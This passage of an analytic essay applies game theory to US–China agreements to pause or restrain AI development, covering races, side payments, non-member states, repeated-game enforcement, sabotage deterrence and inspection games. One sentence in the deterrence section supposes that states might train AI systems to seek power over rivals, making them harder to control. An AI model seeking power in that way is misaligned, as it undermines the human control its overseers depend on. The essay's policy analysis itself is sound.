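| 10 | Both pause (Safe Harmony) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |

The payoffs at *C* = 2 show why the follower cheats. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

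| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

Racing alone raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, which is worth the danger at this value of *C*. It would raise the leader's chance only from 88 to 97 percent, and the leader would then lose control 15 percent of the time. The leader would therefore pause if the follower did, even if losing control were no worse than losing the race.

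Inequality can therefore make a pause easier or harder to keep. At *C* = 2, equal states could keep a pause if they trusted each other, but the follower in the unequal pair would not pause even if it trusted the leader. At *C* = 5, the unequal pair needs no trust, because the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too.

The LessWrong post in the previous section treats doom as at least nine times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues measure from defeat instead of from a world without a race, so nine times as bad becomes *C* = 4 on their scale. With a gap of 0.2, that value is just enough for both states to pause.

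Roussel and colleagues write that racing dominates when the states are nearly equal. In their formulas, the worst case is a slightly larger gap, about 0.13, where both states race for any *C* below 3.1. With a lead that small, the leader cannot safely pause while its rival races, and the follower is close enough to be tempted to race.

The thresholds also depend heavily on the other two quantities, *σ* and *W*. For equal states, doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers them from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16. Reducing *W* to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.81 and 5.91. In the formulas, a high *σ* means only that the stronger state can count less on being first. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always builds superintelligence.

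### A pause that somebody wins

This matters most when both states pause. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause ends with one state winning safely, and each state has the same chance of winning as in an open race. They present their result as a case for a moratorium, but the pause they model is closer to the slow and careful race of Abraham and colleagues than to a ban on building superintelligence.

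In the model, when both states race, they add danger without changing either's chance of winning, so both are always better off if both pause. This preference is built into the model, so the model cannot produce a deadlock. The model also assumes that careful development is completely safe. If a careful winner still had a 10 percent chance of losing control, pausing would remove only a third of the danger.

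The leader's willingness to pause also depends on whether it expects to win anyway. Suppose instead that a pause means nobody builds superintelligence, and that both states value this outcome at 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat. In the example with a gap of 0.2, the value of a pause would then fall from 0.88 to 0.5 for the leader and rise from 0.12 to 0.5 for the follower.

If a state that broke such a ban were certain to win, it would get 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so each state would comply only if *C* were above 2.3. That threshold is lower than the follower's previous one of 3.6 but much higher than the leader's, which was below zero. If *C* were below about 1.7, the leader would prefer even mutual racing to the ban, and the game would be a deadlock.

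The model partly supports the claim that a leader gains from slowing down, provided the slower race preserves its lead. It does not show that a leader gains from a ban. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments have set up, but they do not estimate any government's value of *C*.

### When the rival gains more

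A state may also refuse an agreement it would gain from if its rival would gain more. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made this objection to scholars who thought international institutions could help states cooperate even with no authority above them. He was defending realism, which treats competition for power as the central fact of international politics. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, he argues that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its part in it if it expects its partners to gain more, even if its own gains are large.

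Suppose a deal is worth 3 to the follower and 5 to the leader. A follower that considers only its own gain accepts. It would refuse if it subtracted more than 60 percent of the leader's gain from its own, so its decision depends on how much reason it has to count the leader's gain as a loss.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that a state's concern about its rival's gains comes from the constraints the state faces. Earlier writers had mostly attributed this concern to what states want. In Powell's model, the same state can care a great deal about its rival's gains in one situation and much less in another. By this reasoning, a government should ask how its rival could use the extra gain against it. A medical discovery that AI made possible would be hard to use against anyone, but a larger stock of AI chips might help a rival win the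 AI race.

A rival can use its advantage without starting a war. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) considers two states whose arms also influence how they settle other disputes. If AI capability works the same way, a leader that kept its lead under an agreement would also keep more bargaining power in negotiations over trade or territory. A follower could reasonably count that against the agreement even if it expected peace.

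How much worries about relative gains prevent cooperation depends on the underlying game and the number of competitors. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but matter much less if the game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

In the first section's trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, while a state that races alone gets 3 and leaves its rival with 1. A state competitive enough to subtract more than a third of its rival's payoff from its own would race alone, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and 2 for racing alone, it would have to subtract more than 80 percent. A government that sees a race as nearly suicidal can therefore be very competitive and still want an agreement.

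Snidal also found that relative gains matter even less with more than two competitors. Suppose the deal gives the follower 3 and the leader 5, while a third state, just as threatening as the leader, gains nothing. The follower's two rivals then gain 2.5 on average, so the follower accepts even if it subtracts that whole average from its own gain. This is only limited reassurance for AI agreements, because two countries lead in AI and each worries mainly about the other.

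A freeze on AI capability preserves the leader's lead, but it can still benefit the follower, depending on how the gap would have changed without it. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 and the follower's is 80. If the leader improves by 20 percent a year and the follower by 30 percent, the follower overtakes within three years, by 176 to 173, so a freeze would keep it in second place. If the follower improves by only 10 percent a year, it falls to 62 percent of the leader's level over the same period, so a freeze that kept it at 80 percent would be a relative gain.

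The two governments may also disagree about which of them is gaining on the other. Both will see a freeze as a loss if each expects to pull ahead, but both may welcome it if each fears falling further behind. Better information about each other's progress could therefore make agreement easier in the first case and harder in the second.

States sometimes accept a freeze that favours their rival. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post, gives the example of the 1993 border agreement between India and China, which confirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed in 1962. The post counts this as a relative loss for India, which got less than it wanted while China kept what it had. A follower in AI might also accept such a freeze if it thought that continuing to compete would leave it worse off, though a border changes far less from year to year than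 a lead in AI.

### Paying the follower to stop

If an agreement leaves the follower worse off, the leader can offer it something in return, which economists call a side payment. In the Subversion example with *C* = 2, the follower gains about 0.09 by racing while the leader pauses, and the leader loses 0.37 as a result. If the leader paid the follower an amount between those two figures to pause as well, both would gain. This assumes the payment is worth as much to the follower as it costs the leader.

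A seal treaty shows how such a payment can work. The economist Scott Barrett describes it in *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter in a report for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. By the early twentieth century, hunters had nearly wiped out the North Pacific's fur seals. The seals bred on Russian and American land, but Canadians and Japanese killed them at sea, which was wasteful.

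In 1911, the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which signed for Canada, banned hunting seals at sea. The United States and Russia, where the seals bred, gave Canada and Japan a share of the skins. A later version, signed in 1957, set this share at 15 percent of the annual harvest. If the members could not agree on how to deal with a violation, any of them could give notice and end the whole treaty nine months later. Barrett considers the possibility of termination a strong incentive to comply, because all four countries expected to lose from a return to open hunting.

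Canada and Japan were paid every year, so each side could stop complying if the other did. A leader in AI could try to copy this by giving the follower regular access to medicines, software or other products of its AI systems. A promise to share the benefits of superintelligence once the leader had built it would be harder to enforce this way, because by then the follower would have given up its chance to compete, and a leader with a decisive advantage would have no selfish reason to share them.

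The leader can promise the follower much less if payment depends on the follower pausing. In the Subversion example, the leader would have to promise about 34 percent of the value of winning if it paid the follower regardless, but about 10 percent would be enough if it paid only a follower that had paused. With conditional payment, the leader has to be able to tell whether the follower complied, and the follower needs assurance that the leader won't invent a violation to avoid paying.

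Barrett gives another reason for caution about payments in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999). Where countries have to enforce an agreement themselves, he explains, compensation alone has virtually no effect on how much cooperation they can sustain. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did use payments, but he argues that these mainly shifted the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to keep paying poor countries to cut theirs. A benefit-sharing deal on AI would similarly require enforcing two promises instead of one.

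Access to chips could attract China to an agreement, since the United States restricts what it can buy, but a country would also need chips to break the agreement. A shipment of AI chips would shorten the time a follower needed to catch up if it cheated, whereas the seal skins Japan received did not help it hunt more seals. Renting out processing power in data centres that the leader controls would be safer for the leader, because it could cut off access, but that risk would make the offer less valuable to the follower.

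Some scholars have argued that relative gains need not prevent trade between rivals. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) expected security worries not to hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, partly because there were several major powers and their alliances could shift. He also expected trade between the countries that threatened each other most to produce only small relative gains. The trade in AI chips fits neither condition well, because there are two main rivals and chips bear directly on their contest. Liberman also argued that economic conflict can itself make a rival more threatening. This still applies, since restrictions on chips slow the follower but may also convince it that it needs to win.

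### Countries outside the deal

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind other countries. They would benefit from the lower risk of catastrophe without accepting any limits, which gives them a reason to stay out. Barrett has studied this problem in environmental treaties, where every country benefits from cleaner air or healthier fish stocks whether or not it contributed.

A report for the FAO gives an example of ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Every unit of pollution that any country removes benefits all ten, but each further unit a country removes costs it more than the last. Countries outside the treaty consider only their own benefit, while members choose what is best for the members as a group. The ten countries' combined benefits, after costs, total 38,000 if none joins and 200,000 if all do.

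If all ten countries joined the treaty, any member would gain by leaving, and members would keep leaving until only three remained. Each member would then get 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. An outsider that became the fourth member would get only 5,600, because it would have to do much more work itself, so it stays out. With three members, the ten countries get 57,200 in total, which achieves about 12 percent of the possible improvement.

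The three members stay together because they do more when another country joins and less when one leaves. This punishment for leaving is credible, because doing less is then in the remaining members' own interest, but it is weak. With the costs and benefits in this example, the treaty never keeps more than three members, however many countries there are. Other assumptions produced stable treaties with anything from no members to every country, but large memberships appeared only where cooperation added little to what countries would have done anyway. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) reached a similarly pessimistic result with a second model, in which countries deal with each other indefinitely and can renegotiate.

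Barrett argues that getting countries to take part in a treaty is harder than getting them to comply. A country can usually leave legally by giving notice, so a treaty that cannot deter countries from leaving can do little about cheating. If it can deter leaving, it can also deter cheating, because the worst a cheat could credibly do is act as though it had left. Full membership does not prove that a treaty works, since negotiators can get every country to join by asking for very little. Barrett also finds that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve the most, because countries then have the strongest temptation to let others do the work, and stopping them takes penalties that would also hurt the countries imposing them.

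Outsiders threaten an agreement on superintelligence more than one on pollution, for two reasons. Pollution adds up, so one more outsider makes the problem only slightly worse, but a single outsider that built superintelligence could cause the catastrophe the members gave up their own projects to prevent. Outsiders also gain more from racing once the leaders stop. In Barrett's example, each outsider removes the same amount of pollution however many others join, whereas a country with little hope of beating the United States and China to superintelligence would have a better chance if both had paused.

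Katzke and Futerman's example from the first section shows how easily other countries might upset a deal between two powers. Under the agreement, Washington abstained because the 5 percent chance of a Chinese project was less than the 10 percent danger of its own. If other countries together have a 6 percent chance of building superintelligence, and Washington fears their success as much as China's, the chance that somebody builds it is almost 11 percent. Washington then prefers its own project again, even though China has kept its word.

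Roussel and colleagues also expect a pause to be harder to achieve with more competitors, although their model has only two. In their formulas, a state far behind a pausing leader is the hardest to persuade to stop racing. With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, it stops only if *C* is above about 4.2. But such a state is also unlikely to win. With a gap of 0.5, racing raises its chance from 0.7 percent to 2.9 percent. The model omits the cost of racing, and few governments would pay for an enormous computing project with so little chance of winning. So the two powers mainly need to worry about the few countries that could build such a project, and about countries willing to host one for somebody else.

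Most governments have neither the chips nor the expertise to compete, so they can stay out of a two-power agreement without doing much harm. Wealthy middle powers with large data centres would have to accept the same limits as the two leaders and apply them to foreign companies that moved their work there to escape the rules at home.

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands matter most because they make most of the advanced chips, memory and manufacturing equipment that a large AI project uses. If they reported their sales and refused to supply projects that broke the agreement's limits, outsiders would struggle to compete, and cheating would become harder for the United States and China.

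Barrett's work suggests that having so few of these producers is an advantage. The fur seal treaty needed only four signatures, and each member knew that its own departure could end it. A chip producer would be in a similar position if its refusal to cooperate would cause both powers to resume racing, since it would share the danger. But a country whose cooperation the others cannot replace can also demand a lot in return. Turning away customers would cost the producers a great deal of money, so the two powers would probably have to compensate them or guarantee them other orders.

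The agreement could also restrict trade with countries that stayed out, as the Montreal Protocol did. Barrett argues that such threats are credible mainly when production would otherwise move to non-members, because members then have their own reason to carry them out. This should hold for AI chips, since a government that had paused its own work would not want to supply the hardware for another country's superintelligence. If members expected every other member to enforce the restrictions, a middle power would lose access to chips by staying out, and joining would become more attractive as more countries joined.

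Barrett thinks penalties are fair only against countries that benefit from an agreement without contributing, so he pairs them with compensation. A middle power that sees little danger in AI might regard the restrictions as an attempt by two rich countries to keep everyone else behind. Offering it access to safe AI systems would answer part of that complaint and give it something to lose by leaving. Without such an offer, the threat of a chip cutoff might encourage it to build its own chip industry, and the threat would no longer work once it had one.

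## Repeated dealings and the credibility of promises

In the one-shot models, a state that cheats on a restrained rival keeps whatever it gains. But governments deal with each other year after year, so reciprocity can sustain an agreement. A state that discovers its rival cheating resumes racing permanently.

### When the threat to resume racing is enough

Suppose the states play the same prisoner's dilemma every period. In each period, a state receives *T* if it cheats while its rival complies, *C* if both show restraint and *R* if both race, where *T* > *C* > *R*. Let *δ* be the weight, from 0 to 1, that a government gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's.

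If both states comply forever, each gets *C* + *δC* + *δ*²*C* and so on, which adds up to *C*/(1 − *δ*). A state that cheats gets *T* once and *R* in every later period. Complying is at least as good if

*C*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δR*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*).

The fraction's numerator is the gain from one period of cheating, and its denominator is that gain plus what the state loses in each later period of open racing.

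With *T* = 3.2, *C* = 2.5 and *R* = 1.0, the fraction is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. A government could value next year's payoff at only a third of this year's and still comply. If the rival needs *n* periods to discover a breach, a government that cheats collects *T* for *n* periods, and *δⁿ* must be at least 0.32 for it to comply.

| Periods before discovery | Lowest *δ* at which states comply | Highest chance per period that the game ends |
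|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 25% |

The last column shows a government that cares as much about the future as the present but thinks the game may end, for example because AGI arrives. If it thinks the chance of this is 30 percent a year, it will keep an agreement if its rival would discover cheating within two years, but not if discovery would take four. The weakest point of the argument is the assumption that cheating doesn't affect how the game ends.

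The condition covers only the temptation to cheat on a rival that complies, so it leaves out the payoff from restraining alone, but that payoff still affects whether a state is willing to start restraining. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium however often the game repeats, since no state gains by stopping alone. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but each government must still expect the other to cooperate. A state tempted to cheat must also believe that its rival would resume racing in response, which in Gan's model depends on whether restarting would leave the rival better off.

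### More players and false alarms

Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane found in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) that reciprocity between states works better when governments have long time horizons, when the stakes recur regularly, and when each side learns quickly and reliably what the other has done. It becomes harder as the number of states grows, because a state then has to identify which one cheated, aim its response at that country, and have enough reason of its own to punish it.

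An agreement between the United States and China would avoid most of these difficulties, but a wider one would not, because a state that responds to a breach by restarting its own AI programme harms every member, including those that complied.

More members also mean more mistakes. If each member has a 2 percent chance per period of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 4 percent with two members and 18 percent with ten.

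False alarms only slightly weaken the incentive to comply. Suppose one occurs with probability *f* in each period in which both states comply, and a real breach is always detected after one period. The condition for compliance becomes *δ*(1 − *f*) ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*). With *f* at 10 percent, the lowest *δ* that satisfies it rises only from 0.32 to 0.35.

False alarms do far more damage to the agreement itself, because the first one ends it for good. If the chance of a false alarm is 10 percent per period, the agreement has about a one in three chance of lasting ten periods. With *δ* at 0.9, an agreement without false alarms is worth 25 to each state, and permanent racing is worth 10. False alarms reduce the agreement's value to about 18, which removes almost half of what each state would have gained over permanent racing.

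A milder punishment works better in this example. If both states race for one period after an alarm and then return to restraint, the agreement is worth almost 24 to each, and the threat of that one period still deters cheating. A punishment this mild is harder to use with AI, because states keep whatever capability they gain during it. If one state pulls ahead after a mistaken alarm, the other may not want to return to restraint.

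### When one breakout settles everything

Reciprocity works only if the victim of a breach can retaliate. If a state can gain a decisive advantage by breaking the agreement once, the others will have no later chance to punish it.

Even a small chance that cheating will bring a decisive advantage can undo an agreement. Suppose the payoffs are the same and *δ* is 0.9, but each period of hidden cheating also brings some chance of a decisive advantage worth 100. If the rival discovers cheating after one period, complying is still better as long as that chance is below about 16 percent. If discovery takes four periods, a 3 percent chance in each is enough to make cheating the better choice. If the advantage were worth only 40, the limits would be about 47 percent for discovery after one period and 10 percent for discovery after four.

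Political scientists have studied the difficulty of making credible promises as a cause of war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the observation that fighting is costly, so some settlement should leave both sides better off than a war would. One of its explanations for why states fight anyway is the commitment problem. A state that expects to become stronger can't bind itself not to demand more later, so its rival may prefer to attack now. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of bargaining breakdown to large, rapid shifts in power.

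Suppose two states divide benefits worth 10 this year and 90 over all later years. If they go to war, each loses 10 and the winner gets everything. State A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, but State B is building an AI system that will cut that chance to 20 percent by next year.

If A attacks now, it has a 60 percent chance of winning 100 and loses 10 by fighting, so it expects 50. B expects 30. If A waits, B can hand over at most 10 this year. Next year, A would have only a 20 percent chance of winning the remaining 90 and would again lose 10 by fighting, so it would expect 8 from a war, and B would have no reason to offer more. Waiting is therefore worth at most 18 to A, so A attacks. Both would do better with a deal that gave A 55 and B 45, but B would have to keep handing over A's share long after A had lost the power to force it to. If A's chance of winning had fallen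 only to 58 percent, waiting could have been worth about 52, and the two could have stayed at peace.

A promise to hold back in AI has the same defect if keeping it lets one state leap ahead. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon model two states that choose in each period whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives. In their model, as the rivals come to believe that AGI is near, verification deters cheating less because little time remains to punish it.

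Fear of catastrophe still deters a state from risking a disaster it would suffer too, but Sytsma and Moon find that it doesn't deter cheating that only improves the state's chance of reaching AGI first. Close to AGI, the only threats or rewards that might still work are ones tied to what happens after AGI is reached. Sytsma and Moon advise governments to create these early, while ordinary punishment can still support them.

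### Whether a lead would be decisive

Thirty years after his article on war, Fearon wrote about AGI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that the first state to develop AGI still could not conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons, because it would have to destroy the rival's whole nuclear force in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence against it.

A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that any AI system could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also deploy decoys, choose its moves at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If the attacker built a missile shield, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices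 into the attacker's country in advance. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, which he considers fanciful.

Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which is far poorer than the United States or China but is quite safe from invasion because of its nuclear weapons. He compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which size and strength decide. Since nuclear weapons arrived, it has been more like an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can prevail.

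If this is right, a betrayed nuclear power survives a rival's breakout, and the two states will deal with each other again. But nuclear threats are credible only when vital interests are at stake. A state with a long lead could still gain much in trade, influence and disputed territory, and Fearon accepts that AGI could help it seize marginal territory or temporarily cripple an enemy's military communications. No government would start a nuclear war over a secret training run. Nuclear weapons therefore limit what a state can gain by cheating but do little to punish the cheating. They also do not help against a loss of control, on which Fearon says he has no considered view.

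In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of the race would have a decisive lead. AI may improve through many small steps, none of which gives a state power over a rival one step behind. A state at step thirty might dominate one at step fifteen, but it would first have to get that far ahead.

A rival could steal the leader's model, copy some of its abilities by training on its answers, or sabotage the leader's data centres. One estimate is that AI companies are at only level two or three on a five-level scale of security against theft. If AI systems rapidly built ever better successors, the leader might pull further ahead, but such speed would also make it more likely that nobody controls the result, and a state that has lost control of its systems has no advantage to use.

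They express the argument as a change in payoffs. Applying the repeated-game condition to their numbers shows how much it would help an agreement.

| Assumptions | Cheating | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing | Lowest *δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Winning may also not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

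In the last row, a state gains nothing by cheating, so it will comply without being threatened if it expects restraint from its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely only on the order of their numbers. The result is not very sensitive to the exact values, though. If cheating were still worth 3.2, the lowest *δ* that sustains compliance would be only 0.09.

Their reasons for doubting a decisive lead are weaker. Theft and sabotage work only while AI projects are badly protected, and they accept that AI might help developers defend their systems. An agreement that depended on easy theft would weaken whenever either side improved its security. Rivals might also see better security as preparation for a breakout.

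They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that starts racing may convince its rival that it must race too. They decline to say whether a state should race if its rival were certain to do so.

### When repetition makes rivalry worse

Dealing with a rival repeatedly may also increase hostility. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. In the first, which they play only once, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which intensifies the competition.

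The textbook result is the opposite because it assumes that every period offers the same payoffs, whatever happened before. In a technology race, the effects of one period carry over into the next. Suppose a state loses 2 by sabotaging its rival and gains 1 in each period that the rival is set back. Sabotage isn't worthwhile over a single period, but if the setback lasts for ten, the state gains up to 10 from it. Repetition then raises the value of both attacking and cooperating. The decisive weapons in Root's models suggest this explanation, since a state that gets them first will be stronger in every later round.

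The textbook game also has no last round that the players can foresee. If both states know the tenth round is the last, neither can punish cheating in it, so both will cheat. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they cheat in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive and end the game, which helps sustain cooperation, but a state can bring that end closer by racing. In the multi-round model from RAND by Abraham and colleagues, cooperation depended on how soon the countries expected AGI.

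Root's last model adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of AI to other actors. In this model, these dangers could create conditions for cooperation. A 5 percent chance of catastrophe in each period becomes a chance of about 40 percent over ten periods, so a government might accept one more round of racing but not ten.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about shared danger. In the model, two rivals already racing decide when to deploy AGI, and a catastrophe harms both equally, whichever of them causes it. The harm therefore cancels out when each compares going first with going second, and both deploy too early, sometimes even when they expect to lose by it. Making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow them down. It widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at a loss,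 which Tan calls the suicide region. Smaller disasters along the way don't stop the race either, because the winner's prize is as large as before.

A state's best choice depends on whether it can reduce the danger by holding back. In Tan's model it can't, because the rival will deploy anyway. But as in the one-shot games, a state may do better to stop even if its rival carries on, provided that a second project adds enough danger. If the first project alone is likely to cause the disaster, Tan's result is closer to the truth.

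Tan suggests ending the suicide region either by making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm or by sharing the prize so that coming second is less frightening. A government could impose liability on its own companies, but no court could collect from a state with a decisive advantage, and nobody could collect after an extinction. Tan maintains that liability would still deter unsafe deployment beforehand, but a government has little reason to fear a penalty nobody could impose. Sharing the prize requires the winner to keep its word, which raises the commitment problem again.

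### Laws, signals and trade

Domestic law can make a government's promise more credible by helping it prove to its rival that it is complying. Sytsma and Moon point out that a state can't prove this if it can't see what its own AI companies are doing. In the RAND model, each state therefore decides how much oversight to impose on its industry before the repeated game begins. Sytsma and Moon recommend registers of computing hardware, licences, data centre audits and compulsory incident reports.

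Whether restraint is feasible depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome. The other state may therefore have a selfish reason to help it build oversight, through technical assistance or shared monitoring. Even if both states would prefer restraint, each may fail to build the oversight because it doubts that the other will.

A law doesn't remove the commitment problem, because a legislature can repeal it and a government can exempt secret military work. But repeal usually takes time and happens in public, so the rival gets some warning. Oversight also means that more officials and company staff know what is happening, which makes a secret breach harder to organise.

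States can also send costly signals, which are steps that would not be worthwhile for a state planning to cheat. Suppose a government offers to move half its AI chips to data centres that both sides monitor. The loss might be 1 for a state that means to comply, which gives up some convenience, and 5 for a state planning a breakout, which gives up chips it needs. If the rival's trust is worth 3 to either kind of state, only the one that means to comply makes the offer. Both kinds can give a speech about peaceful intentions equally easily, so the rival learns nothing from it. The move also has to be hard to reverse, since a government that means to comply today may have a successor that doesn't.

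Trade gives states another way to punish a breach. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage proposes making access to advanced chips, chip design software and large cloud services depend on compliance with verified safety standards. Suppliers could end exports to a country that broke the rules, or switch off chips remotely. Wider measures could include tariffs, limits on financial transactions, visa bans and embargoes. He would also reward compliance, for instance with early access to commercial AI products.

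Suppose such penalties reduce a cheating state's payoff by 1 in every period after discovery. In the first example, they lower the required *δ* from 0.32 to 0.22 if discovery takes one period, but only from 0.75 to 0.68 if it takes four. They help less when discovery is slow because they start later, and they don't help at all if the cheating state has already won a decisive advantage by then.

Brundage wants a range of responses to violations, each with a clearly specified trigger, to make enforcement more credible. This range would also limit the damage from false alarms, because governments can lift a tariff more easily than they can undo a year of racing. But trade penalties also hurt the country that imposes them, so a state that cheats may expect them to be brief. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong, perhaps responding even to small violations,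 and they note that few people have made concrete proposals for it.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

A state could also try to stop a breakout before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference, escalate to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres.

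If this threat worked, it would provide the punishment that reciprocity can't when a lead is decisive. In the earlier example, with discovery after one period and an advantage worth 100, a state complied only if cheating had less than about a 16 percent chance of winning that advantage. If its rival could stop four out of five attempts, the state would comply as long as cheating had less than a 79 percent chance of winning if not stopped.

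That success rate may be unachievable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit the necessary targets without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that destroying large data centres wouldn't stop progress in algorithms and chips. As these improve and developers learn to spread training across many sites, a state will eventually be able to advance without the large installations its rival is watching. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI development but not halt it permanently.

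The threat also gets more dangerous as projects become better protected. If AI helps developers find and repair weaknesses in their own software, cyberattacks and covert sabotage may stop working, leaving only missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how this could lead to war by mistake if a government wrongly believes that its rival is training a dangerous system in a particular data centre and fires on the site to keep its threat credible. Deterrence also requires both governments to understand beforehand that certain projects will provoke an attack. A leader who doesn't think AI is that important may ignore the warning.

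They are unsure whether such a system would carry more risk of nuclear war than an open race, which also risks escalation. It might buy time for safety research, but it might also encourage states to train AI systems to seek power over their rivals, which could make those systems harder for anyone to control.

Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, shows why states may not cooperate in keeping themselves vulnerable. A government that fears an attack on its AI projects can conceal and harden them, add spare capacity, threaten retaliation, or reassure its rival. Protecting every weak point would be expensive, and an attacker could target any that remained. Retaliation is difficult if nobody knows who carried out a covert attack. Mueller also notes that China might not want to attack if it expected to let American companies develop AGI first, then copy their work and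 put it to better use.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States instead make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the AI race or slow it. A state that could withstand its rival's lead would have less to fear from a breakout, so it could accept an agreement under which cheating would take longer to detect. But the same protection would make the state's own AI projects harder to disable, which weakens the threat that MAIM relies on.

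An agreement could make threats of force somewhat less dangerous by establishing what would provoke them. Brundage distinguishes a pre-emptive strike, which a state launches partly because there are no agreed rules, from a threat by a group of complying states to act against a clear violation. He reserves such threats for extreme cases, such as AI systems that help spread weapons of mass destruction. The target would at least know what it must not do, provided that both sides could observe whether it had done it.

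## How much monitoring it takes to deter cheating

Monitoring can deter cheating without finding every breach. It has to find enough of them, early enough for the other side to respond, that cheating isn't worth the risk.

### Inspection as a game

Since the early 1960s, game theorists have studied how much monitoring it takes to deter cheating, first for a nuclear test ban and later for treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party keeps an obligation it may want to break.

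*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket inspectors in Munich. If a ticket costs 3 euros and the fine for travelling without one is 60, checking just over 5 percent of passengers is enough to make someone who thinks only about money buy a ticket, since 5 percent of 60 is 3.

A treaty works the same way. Say that a state gains *d* from a breach that goes unnoticed and loses *b* if the inspector detects it, compared with complying. If the chance of detection is *q*, cheating is worth (1 − *q*)*d* − *qb*. Complying is better when

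*q* > *d*/(*d* + *b*).

With the payoffs from the first repeated game in the previous section, *d* is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 and *b* is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. The state complies if the chance of detection is above 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent, which is also the lowest *δ* in that game.

If false alarms harm the inspector as well as the accused state, an inspector who is sure the state is complying has no reason to inspect. But once inspections stop, the state can cheat safely. In Avenhaus's model, the state therefore cheats just often enough to keep inspections worthwhile. Suppose inspections detect 90 percent of breaches and raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time, and detecting a breach benefits the inspector ten times as much as a false alarm harms it. The state then cheats about once in 180 periods.

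The inspector can do better by announcing its plan in advance and binding itself to follow it. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a book by Avenhaus and Canty, explores this idea. In the 2004 model, the state complies when the inspector does this. A treaty that fixes the inspections in advance has this advantage over one that lets each government decide whether to inspect.

The inspector may also have only a few inspections. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) finds that if the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other party complies as long as inspections remain. A state that knows the last inspection has been used no longer risks being caught by one, so under a treaty with an annual quota, the inspector should save at least one inspection until the end of the year.

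Detection also has to come in time. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001), in *Timely inspection and deterrence*, add a "critical time", the longest a breach can go undetected without defeating the agreement's purpose. In an AI agreement, the response window sets this limit.

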